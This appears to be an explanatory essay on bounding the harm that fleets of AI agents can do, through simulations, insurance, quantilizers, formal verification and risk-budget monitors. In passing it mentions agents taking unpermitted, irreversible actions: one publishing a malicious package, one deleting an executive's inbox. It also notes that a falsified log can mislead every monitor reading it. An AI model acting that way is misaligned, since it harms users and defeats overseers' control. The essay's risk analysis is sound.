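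Nagaraj and Lee found the same effect in a simulation of 500,000 sessions, 3 per cent of them under attack. The average financial loss was $1,775, but multiplying the average of each factor gave $838. Attacks accounted for 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative, with inputs chosen to be plausible rather than estimated from real agents, so the factor of 2.1 between the two results is not a correction to apply elsewhere. The direction of the error is more dependable, because multiplying averages understates the loss whenever one event worsens every factor.

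The simulation also gives some guidance on choosing scenarios. Changing one factor at a time usually broke only some of the company's limits, but moderately worsening all the factors at once, as in a coordinated attack, broke every limit, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3.

The product is an average, but a planner can turn it into a worst case by assuming that the harmful action happens and that nobody repairs anything. The worst case is then the harm per record multiplied by the blast radius, or $1 million in the example. The planner doesn't have to estimate the hazard or how well the company detects attacks, but does have to be sure that the agent can reach only 10,000 records and that a leaked record never costs more than $100.

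### Why a reserve of money isn't enough

A bank covers the loan losses it expects through the interest it charges, and it holds capital against larger losses. The international formula bases the amount of capital on a level of loss that the bank has only a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding. The method works because a dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss wherever in the bank the loss occurs.

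Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing equivalent to capital exists for the risks of AI agents, for three reasons. First, money, privacy and legal compliance have no common unit. Second, the protections a company has instead of capital, such as human review, backups and narrow permissions, are not interchangeable, since an hour of a reviewer's time can't restore a deleted file. These protections also have diminishing returns. In the simulation, the first units of review each cut the tail loss by about $4,056, and the last by $589. Third, reserves can replace lost money, but they can't undo irreversible harm such as the theft of a dataset.

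This argument is convincing for leaked records and deleted data, but it goes too far as a case against reserves. The purchasing agents' losses are financial, and a reserve of $2.5 million would fully cover one capped order from each of them. A reserve can also compensate people whose records have leaked and keep the company in business, although the records stay public.

### A larger fleet doesn't dilute a shared fault

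Pooling many small risks normally makes the total more predictable. Nagaraj and Lee show where this stops when every agent runs on the same model. They split each agent's loss into a part of its own and a part that comes from a fault in the shared model. As the fleet grows, the agents' own losses average out, but the shared loss doesn't. The fleet's expected shortfall per agent, here the average over the worst 1 per cent of days, approaches

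M × p ÷ 0.01 + m

Here *M* is the loss per agent from the shared fault, *p* is the fault's daily probability (at most 1 per cent), and *m* is the average of the agents' own losses.

Suppose the shared fault has a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring each day and costs $10,000 per agent, and the agents' own losses average $100 a day. The formula gives a floor of $5,100 per agent, although the average daily loss is only $150. If the agents failed only independently, the figure would fall towards $100 as the fleet grew. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a single agent needed $2,245 of protection. The amount per agent fell to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 in a fleet of 256 that shared a model.

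Someone still has to estimate *M* and *p*, and rare failures are hard to measure. But the formula does rule out the argument that a provider with a million agents is safer per agent than one with a thousand.

Running several different models can lower the floor if a fault in one doesn't affect the others. But agents that react to each other may partly undo this. If each agent passes on half of its peers' average behaviour, the floor doubles. Nagaraj and Lee also show that if agents copy each other more under stress, even a fleet whose agents all run different models can have a shared loss.

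A fault may also spread from agent to agent. Suppose each agent can reach ten others on average, and a compromise has a 15 per cent chance of passing to each of them. One compromised agent then compromises 1.5 others on average. In a large random network, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58 per cent of the fleet. Cutting the probability to 9 per cent lowers the average to 0.9, and outbreaks then stay small. Alternatively, the company could divide the fleet into ten isolated groups, so that an outbreak from a single starting point reaches at most about 6 per cent of the fleet. An attacker who got into all ten groups at once could still reach 58 per cent. The 58 and 6 per cent figures are approximations for large fleets. Isolation doesn't depend on knowing how the first agent was compromised.

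### Does only prevention work?

The monograph's main conclusion is that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and that monitoring, review and backup cannot replace it. Nagaraj and Lee support this with a theorem. In their example, the company will accept an average loss of $2,500 over the worst 1 per cent of sessions. In the worst case they consider, each session has a 0.59 per cent chance of an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. These transfers alone raise that average to at least $29,700, and to about $148,000 in the simulation, where most transfers exceed the $50,000 minimum.

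But the theorem assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible transfer, and its result that more review doesn't help follows from that assumption. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if reviewers stop some share of the transfers, the figure falls in proportion. Stopping 90 per cent would bring it down to $14,800, which is still too high. Reaching $2,500 would take a little over 98.3 per cent. Review is probably not good enough in this example, but that is because reviewers would miss too many transfers, not because the harm is irreversible.

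Nagaraj and Lee don't make that assumption in their own first simulation, where reviewers stop nine out of ten harmful actions they examine, including irreversible transfers.

Their definition of prevention is also broad. It includes confirmation steps, compulsory delays before a payment settles, and commitments made in stages, because each changes what the agent can do by itself. By this standard, software that refuses an order before it goes out is prevention, even though it works while the agent is running, and so is holding an email until the rest of a task has succeeded. With so much included, the conclusion is close to the truism that people have to stop irreversible harm before it happens.

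A later chapter makes the stronger claim that if a fleet takes a catastrophic irreversible action once every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is 9.5 per cent, however many monitors the company adds. This assumes that the action takes no time and that nothing the monitors do can make it less likely. Some actions are like that, but others come at the end of a long series of steps. Claude Mythos 5, for example, had to get an email address before it could publish its malicious package, and a monitor that stopped it then would have prevented the publication.

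Extra monitors have one weakness that doesn't depend on this assumption. If several of them read the same log, anyone who falsifies the log misleads them all. When half the error variance (a measure of how far readings scatter) is common to every monitor, averaging five of them cuts the total variance by 40 per cent, and averaging a thousand cuts it by just under 50 per cent. A company with five such monitors would probably do better to spend on a payment delay than on a sixth monitor.

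### When agents can only buy and sell

A stress test is much easier to calibrate when the agents have few kinds of action. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a market in which AI agents manage people's savings. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. It can hold only cash and 20 large US stocks, and it can't sell shares it doesn't own.

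These rules set an envelope, or upper limit, on the agents' total sales in the model. If the agents hold 5 per cent of the market, they can sell at most 5 per cent of it, which is about 12 or 13 days of ordinary trading in the model. Their sales can be added together because they are all measured in the same unit. It is harder to estimate how far the sales would push prices down, just as a grid planner knows how many megawatts are involved but not how much damage they would cause.

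Kohli built the simulated markets from stock returns for 1990 to 2022 and measured the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading. The value-at-risk, meaning the fall that only 1 per cent of five-day periods exceed, was 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. The market's ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would have missed the problem.

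Kohli then proposes a fragility index that a supervisor could calculate without seeing any client's account:

(Y × σ × √q) ÷ (1 − k)

*Y* measures how strongly trading moves prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and *q* measures how much the agents' combined net trading varies from day to day. *k* measures feedback, meaning how much more the agents sell when prices fall. All four come from public prices and totals of the agents' trades.

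Kohli tested the index by simulating 240 economies with widely varying settings, calculating the index from the first half of each simulation, and using it to forecast the agents' effect in the second half. In the 80 economies set aside for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation in that effect. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. The typical error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared with the median effect of 0.87. But the index is far more precise than anything available for a general office agent.

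Some of the precision comes from testing the index in the same kind of simulated market that it came from. Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and there are no data yet on how real language-model agents trade at scale. Other investors appear only through their average effect on prices, so nobody in the model steps in to buy when prices fall too far.

The results also qualify Nagaraj and Lee's recommendation to limit shared dependence on one model. Spreading clients evenly over ten AI providers did not measurably reduce market-wide selling. The agents sold together because their automatic risk rules reacted to the same jump in volatility, whichever model had given the advice. Varying the settings of those rules cut the measure of market-wide selling by 52 per cent, and spreading trades over five days cut it by 24 per cent. Combining both with a cap on the agents'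 trading during heavy selling cut it by 63 per cent, at no measurable cost to clients.

Diversity did help when one provider's model went wrong. False bad news pushed the market down by 1.05 per cent when it reached only the agents of a provider with 80 per cent of the clients, and by 0.19 per cent when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. Supervisors should therefore want more providers if they fear a faulty model, but should look at the automatic rules first if they fear a stampede.

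Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, but they would not have lowered the final low of the 2008 crisis, because they sold early and bought again before the bottom. A scenario test based only on 2008 would have missed the risk that they could deepen a crash.

### What a policy limit caps

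An insurer is in a better position than most of its customers because each policy has a limit on what the insurer will pay. If it sells 1,000 policies with an annual limit of $10 million each, it can pay out at most $10 billion in a year. The grid planner used the same kind of multiplication, and both figures cover causes that nobody has imagined.

The limit caps what the insurer pays, but the harm can exceed it. Suppose a company with $15 million of its own buys one of these policies and has to pay the first $1 million of any loss itself.

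| Total harm to others | Insurer pays | Company pays | Left with the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0 | $500,000 | 0 |
| $5 million | $4 million | $1 million | 0 |
| $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |
| $50 million | $10 million | $15 million | $25 million |

In the last row, the insurer has paid everything it promised and the company is bankrupt, but half the harm remains unpaid. Lowering the limit to $5 million would reduce the insurer's risk but leave the victims with $30 million, and neither limit changes what the agent can do.

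The $10 billion maximum is also reassuring only if the insurer could pay it. Suppose that each of the 1,000 customers has a 1 per cent chance of a full $10 million claim each year. If the claims are independent, $190 million will cover them in 199 years out of 200. If one faulty model causes all the customers to claim together, the insurer owes $10 billion in one year out of 100.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list six traditional conditions for insuring a risk. Losses should be accidental, possible to estimate, independent of each other and limited in size, the premium should be affordable, and customers should have no reason to cause the loss. They conclude that reliance on a few AI models is the clearest new problem because it breaks the independence condition. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, lists excessive maximum losses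 among the main difficulties with insuring generative AI, along with large average losses and insurers' lack of information about their customers.

If an agent can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out, its design leaves it open to data theft. Leung and colleagues say such a system needs controls before insurance.

### A $100 billion scenario

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest loss estimate in the current debate. According to Rosanes's account of the report in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a severe AI event could cause about $100 billion in direct losses, and the wider cost could reach trillions if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses used less AI. Staff at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents,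 wrote the report with insurers, academics and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Rosanes describes the $100 billion loss as a scenario, not a forecast. It isn't a maximum either, so it can't serve as an upper bound as the sum of rated powers does for a device fleet. Insurers can still use it to check whether they could pay their share of such a loss. For comparison, the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion of insured losses, and insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk.

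AIUC would profit if more companies bought insurance for their agents. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist predicted a $500 billion market. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Rajiv Dattani, another AIUC co-founder, replied that businesses can't adopt AI unless someone has quantified and managed the risk. AIUC's financial interest is a good reason to ask for the assumptions behind the figure before relying on it, though it doesn't make the scenario wrong.

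Leung and colleagues cite the view of Kevin Kalinich, of the large insurance broker Aon, that insurers may be able to absorb one very large loss at a single customer but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that hits many customers together. Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* quotes a similar warning from a security executive at Check Point, who thinks one flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of organizations. Kalinich is one of AIUC's co-authors, so his warning and the $100 billion scenario are not independent evidence. His reasoning still holds, because a shared model could lead to thousands of claims in the same week.

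The insurers' own total may also be wrong. Rosanes reports AIUC's finding that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from ordinary policies, such as those for cyberattacks, directors' liability and professional mistakes. These policies neither include nor exclude AI, so insurers never priced that risk. If insurers added up the limits on every policy that might conceivably have to pay, the total would include much of their business.

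The cause of a loss is not always clear, even afterwards. Li, an actuary, describes an agent called OpenClaw that irreversibly deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. Reconstructing what it had done, and why, was not straightforward. If a customer's agent did this, the customer might blame the developer, and the developer might say that the customer had given the agent too much access, so each would argue that the other's insurance policy should cover the loss.

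### What underwriters expect

Lloyd's of London is a market in which many separate insurers sell cover. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members on 65 scenarios in which AI could cause an insured loss, and received 144 responses, almost all from underwriters. It analysed the four scenarios with the most answers. Each has a score out of 5 for likelihood and another for the size of the loss.

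| Scenario | Likelihood | Size of loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 2.82 | 3.80 |
| AI malfunction takes a company's systems offline | 3.42 | 2.87 |
| Self-driving car injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 |
| Defective product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 |

The underwriters were only moderately worried. More than half of those who responded to the wrong-advice scenario thought a loss could reach the full policy limit, but no scenario had more than 19 responses. The Association says the answers are opinions, because insurers have little data on claims or on how their customers use AI.

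The scale for the size of a loss stops at the policy limit. A mistake that cost clients $10 million and one that cost them $10 billion would both get the top score if the policy paid at most $10 million. This makes sense for an insurer that wants to know what it might owe, but the scores are not estimates of total harm.

The longer list from the Lloyd's Market Association ranges from a satellite collision to a smart thermostat that damages works of art. The Association marks two scenarios as removed from the survey, both of which would have combined many of the separate casualty or property losses into one event. One scenario about a systemic failure of automated vehicles stayed in, but the survey otherwise mostly covered one loss at a time, so its moderate scores are weak evidence against Kalinich's warning.

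### Taking AI out of the policy

Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI-related claims. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked regulators to allow exclusions for claims that involve AI systems, including agents. Rosanes adds that a standard form dated January 2026 lets insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

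An exclusion reduces uncertainty about the insurer's total by setting part of it to zero. In the table of payments above, the insurer's column would contain only zeros, and after the $50 million accident the victims would be left with $35 million. The agent and its permissions would not change. A company could become more exposed just by renewing its policy without noticing the new clause.

Other insurers are doing the opposite and selling cover that names AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers are treating the threats separately. Some focus on models that become less accurate over time, and others on false statements or deepfake fraud. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, which may not match what the contracts would pay.

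Insurance that covers only named threats still requires a list of causes. A chatbot can cause an expensive loss without a security breach by promising customers a warranty the company never offered. Insurance Business reports that such a loss can fall outside traditional cyber and liability policies. An agent may also lose money in a new way that no policy names. A policy that covers any loss from the agent up to a fixed limit would avoid this problem, but the insurer would be taking on risks it can't estimate.

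According to its published summary, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says AI cover with limits in the billions could be achieved by 2030 if the industry collects incident data and agrees on standards. For the most extreme losses, it suggests a fund owned jointly by the leading AI developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Afroze proposes mutual clubs like those shipowners have used since 1855. All of these would spread a loss over more people and make victims more likely to be paid, but each would pay only up to a limit set by the size of the fund or bond.

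Insurers could reduce the harm itself by making enforced limits a condition of cover. An insurer might require software outside the agent to refuse any payment above $500, or a person to confirm every deletion. AIUC takes a similar approach, certifying agents against its own standard before it insures them. To set such conditions well, an insurer has to know which tools, accounts and files its customers' agents can use. But the Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

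## Can mathematics give a guarantee without a list of actions?

An insurer that can't find out which tools its customers' agents use might accept a guarantee about how the agents choose actions. Jessica Taylor proposed a method that offers one in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the idea. A quantilizer considers the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful employee, might take and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of them, whereas a conventional idealized agent takes whichever action has the highest expected score.

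With *q* = 0.01, a purchasing agent could work as follows:

1. The software draws 1,000 possible orders from a model of what experienced buyers do.
2. It ranks them by expected profit.
3. It keeps the best ten and places one of them at random.

The random choice protects against a faulty score. MIRI's example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If the trade that causes the crash has the highest score, a maximizer makes it every time. If human traders would make it once in a million trades, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes it at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to handing the job to an unrestricted agent, as long as human traders would hardly ever do that.

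### Why the average cost rises at most 100-fold

Let p(a) be the probability that the trusted source takes action *a*, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Keeping only the top 1 per cent of the actions can make any one of them at most 100 times as likely, so

Q(a) ≤ p(a) ÷ q

Now let c(a) be the harm that the action does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

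average cost of the quantilizer ≤ average cost of the trusted source ÷ q

The company can use this bound without listing the harmful actions or even knowing which ones they are. It only needs to know the average harm its trusted source causes.

*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that no other way of choosing has a better guarantee for the same *q*. If a method makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted source does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Penalizing unusual actions doesn't solve this, because the agent may still take the same action every time.

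### Ten thousand quantilizers

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents with *q* = 0.01, and its trusted employees do an average of $1 of harm per decision. Each agent then does at most $100 of harm per decision on average. If the harm adds up across agents, the fleet's average total is at most $1 million per round of decisions. This holds even if the agents' choices are closely linked, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

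Markov's inequality turns this average into a limit on disasters. If losses can't be negative, a loss of at least *L* can't happen with a probability above the average loss divided by *L*, since those losses alone would otherwise push the average too high. The chance of losing $100 million is therefore at most

$1 million ÷ $100 million = 1 per cent

The agents can reach this limit. Suppose one action costs $10,000, all others cost nothing, and employees take the costly action once in 10,000 decisions. The costly action also happens to have the highest score.

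| How the 10,000 decisions are made | Average total loss | Chance of losing $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, independently | $10,000 | Practically zero |
| Quantilizers, each with its own random numbers | $1 million | Practically zero |
| Quantilizers that share the same random numbers | $1 million | 1% |
| Agents that always take the top-scoring action | $100 million | 100% |

The quantilizers are far safer than the maximizers even when they all fail together. But if the fleet makes a round of decisions every day, a 1 per cent risk still allows such a loss on three or four days a year. The bound also never rules a loss out, so without some other limit, the same fleet could have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion.

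### Where does the $1 come from?

The company has to know the average cost of its trusted source, and any mistake in that figure carries over to the fleet's limit. If the employees actually do $5 of harm per decision, the limit is $5 million.

Rare disasters make the figure hard to measure. Suppose an employee could make a mistake that costs $10 million. The mistake adds less than $1 to the average only if it happens less than once in 10 million decisions. By the 3/n rule, the company would need a record of 30 million decisions without such a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, and few purchasing departments have a record that long.

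The trusted source would probably be a language model that has learned to imitate people. The guarantee would then refer to the model's average harm, even though the model may occasionally do things that no employee would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related technique, which rewards an AI model for good results and penalizes it for straying from an imitation of people. The technique tended to amplify simple behaviours of the imitation rather than behaviours like those of the people imitated. The models in the experiments were too weak to test the full theory. A more cautious kind of imitation would solve the problem in principle, but nobody knew a practical way to compute it.

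Choosing *q* also involves a trade-off. With a base cost of $1, setting *q* to 0.01 allows up to $99 of extra hidden harm per decision. The company can be sure of a net gain only if the top 1 per cent of actions earn more than $99 above the ordinary average. Otherwise, it gets a better guarantee by setting *q* to 1, which means imitating its employees exactly.

Hidden benefits complicate this further. Suppose employees' decisions do $100 of unmeasured harm on average, but also $100 of unmeasured good, for instance by keeping suppliers loyal. The employees break even, but a quantilizer might raise the harm to $10,000 and lose the good. *When to use quantilization* therefore requires that the AI not reduce such hidden benefits. If actions can have unlimited hidden effects in either direction, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee.

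### When harmless acts combine

The $1 million limit depends on the assumption that the agents' costs add. If each of 10,000 employees has a 0.5 per cent chance of checking a supplier's website in a given minute, about 50 visits arrive and the site copes easily. If the employees are replaced with quantilizers that score this action highly, each agent's chance can rise to 50 per cent, which would bring about 5,000 visits. A site that fails at 1,000 visits would then almost certainly fail, although the employees would almost never have caused this and no single visit does any harm.

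A company could avoid this by treating the whole fleet's plan as one action. It would draw many complete plans, each containing the decisions of 10,000 employees, and pick one at random from the best 1 per cent. The 1/q limit then covers all harm, including harm from combinations of decisions. But the total scores of complete plans vary much less, relative to their size, than the scores of individual decisions. If the decisions are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, choosing among plans improves the fleet's total score by only a hundredth as much as letting each agent choose for itself.

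The same problem affects one agent that acts many times. If it applies the method separately at each of *T* steps, the limit on the harm of the whole sequence weakens from 1/q to

(1/q)ᵀ

| Steps | Factor when *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10²⁰ |

Suppose ten steps together cause a disaster, and an employee takes each with a probability of 1 per cent. The employee would complete the sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts on average, while a quantilizer that ranks each of these steps highest would complete it every time. To guarantee that it is at most 100 times as likely as the employee to cause a disaster over 50 steps, the quantilizer could discard only about the worst 9 per cent of actions at each step, which would make it little better than the employee.

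*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over time. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action affects what situation comes next.) It gives a reasonably fast procedure for finding the best policy. However, it treats hidden harm as a penalty in the reward and assumes that harms are independent of one another. That assumption suits a series of unrelated purchases much better than a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination.

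### Proving safety against a model of the world

Mathematicians can also try to prove that an agent's effects will be acceptable however it chooses its actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would cause. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification in that model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

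For a self-driving car, the specification might be an ordered set of rules about collisions and traffic law. The world model would describe the car, the weather, the road and how other people might move. While the car drives, monitors check whether these assumptions still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a simpler backup system with fewer goals, such as stopping safely.

The verifier can check the AI's proposed actions, so nobody has to understand how the AI works internally. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system can refuse any action for which it finds no proof.

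Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, partly because the world changes after testing. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but a bridge has a rated load, so it is more like a charger than an office agent.

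Their definition requires the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to overestimate the possibilities. This is an outer approximation, like the sum of rated powers. The proof is only as reliable as this model. In a simple case that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, so a proven policy stays safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least

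(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the chance of failure at each step, is 0.1 per cent, the guaranteed chance of no failure is 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000, even though the proof is correct.

### Can anyone model the finance director?

The office agent shows why sceptics doubt that this can work. It can email a finance director who can pay out $2 million a day, so the world model has to include what the director might do. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both highly accurate and easy to understand, and such a model would itself be a general AI.

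They propose listing things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe for each of them. This is valid, but the proof may not be useful. If the list includes paying whatever an email asks for, the proof can't improve on the $2 million limit. Proving a lower limit requires assuming, for example, that the director always phones the supplier first. The method still depends on predicting people, but it makes the assumption explicit, so the company can check whether the director does phone.

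The physical world poses a similar problem. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in hardware that the proofs didn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

Sceptics go further and suspect that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, stated or not. They also argue that an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, and that if it can, people should be able to build adequate models too.

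This last reply works best for an AI that deliberately plans a takeover. An agent can also do harm without predicting it, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did with its malicious package. The reply about assumptions is stronger, though some approaches need far more of them than others. A $5,000 card limit requires assumptions about the card issuer, whereas a proof that an email will do no harm requires assumptions about everyone who might read it.

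### How the programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to use powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's proposed actions.

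In November 2025 the agency cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialized AI for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, as quoted in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The new director, Ammann, reports in the May 2026 plan *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's suggested applications include a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

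The new plan starts with problems where the difficulty of modelling people matters less, though neither director attributed the change to that difficulty. A firewall lets some data through and blocks the rest, so its specification is much easier to write than one for an agent that corresponds with strangers. A verified firewall could also contain agents more reliably, although it would not determine whether a permitted message was harmful.

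### What a checked proof leaves open

AI has made it much easier to write proofs, which used to be a major obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. Its AI agents took 24 days to convert a human proof of about 15,000 pages.

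People can rely on such a proof without reading it, since Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check one. They still have to understand what the proof establishes. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the classification long before the agents started work, but there is no agreed mathematical statement of "this agent does no harm".

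A company could, for example, prove that its payment software never pays an invoice above $500. The proof would be useful because it would rule out programming errors that break the cap. But the theorem would still hold if a clerk approved a fraudulent invoice for $480, or if the finance director paid $80,000 after reading the agent's email. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and the programme is developing ways for people to examine them.

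Writing a complete specification may be impossible in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a lower bound on the information designers must supply to give an agent a safe objective. For a coding agent, one outcome is a history of future prompts, data and test results, and describing it might take terabytes. The agent may be unable to bring about a given outcome, so the designers would have to describe many of them, perhaps millions or billions. Letting the agent generalize from fewer examples is unlikely to help enough.

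This result concerns objectives that are meant to steer an agent towards good outcomes. A ban on payments above $500 takes one line, because it doesn't have to identify the best use of the money. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that a safety specification, unlike many objectives, must be something a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. The information problem is therefore a strong objection to writing down everything people want, but a much weaker one to proving that an agent obeys a few narrow prohibitions.

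### An allowance for interactions

A company with a sound limit for each part of a system still needs one for the whole. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) shows how a limit for the whole can depend on an assumption about interactions. The paper proposes a monitor that watches an AI system's behaviour and estimates how much risk comes from its data, hardware and model. Each component has a risk budget, and the monitor restricts the system when an estimate gets too high.

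Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be the components' risks, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ their budgets. Banerjee and Raju assume that interactions add at most ε to the total:

total risk ≤ R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + ε

If all three components stay within their budgets, it follows that

total risk ≤ B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + ε

With budgets of $20,000, $10,000 and $30,000 and an ε of $5,000, the total risk is at most $65,000. To be 95 per cent sure of this over 100 time steps, the company could divide the allowed 5 per cent chance of failure equally among the 300 combinations of component and step. Each component's chance of exceeding its budget at any one step must then be at most 1 in 6,000, including any error in the monitor's estimate. Testing this limit for one component at one step would take about 18,000 independent trials without a failure.

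Risk here means average harm, so the $65,000 isn't a maximum loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $65 million would give the same average. The monitor also can't observe the components' risks directly and has to infer them from behaviour.

The choice of ε matters most for fleets. Banerjee and Raju's components belong to one AI system, but the same inequality applies to separate agents. For the two purchasing agents whose combined orders breach the terms of a bank loan, ε must be at least $1 million, ten times the sum of their individual maxima. For the two agents that can leak customer records only by working together, ε is the entire loss. Banerjee and Raju warn that complex systems may require an explicit estimate of the interaction term, and that engineers can't assume it is small.

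Even tiny interactions can add up to a large ε. A fleet of 10,000 agents contains 49,995,000 pairs. If each pair could add just $1 of harm, ε would be almost $50 million, compared with the quantilizers' average of $1 million, and interactions among three or more agents could add more. If the company divided the fleet into ten groups of 1,000 that couldn't affect each other, about 5 million pairs would remain, and ε would fall to about $5 million. Giving the groups separate files and accounts wouldn't be enough to isolate them, because together they could still overload the same supplier's website.
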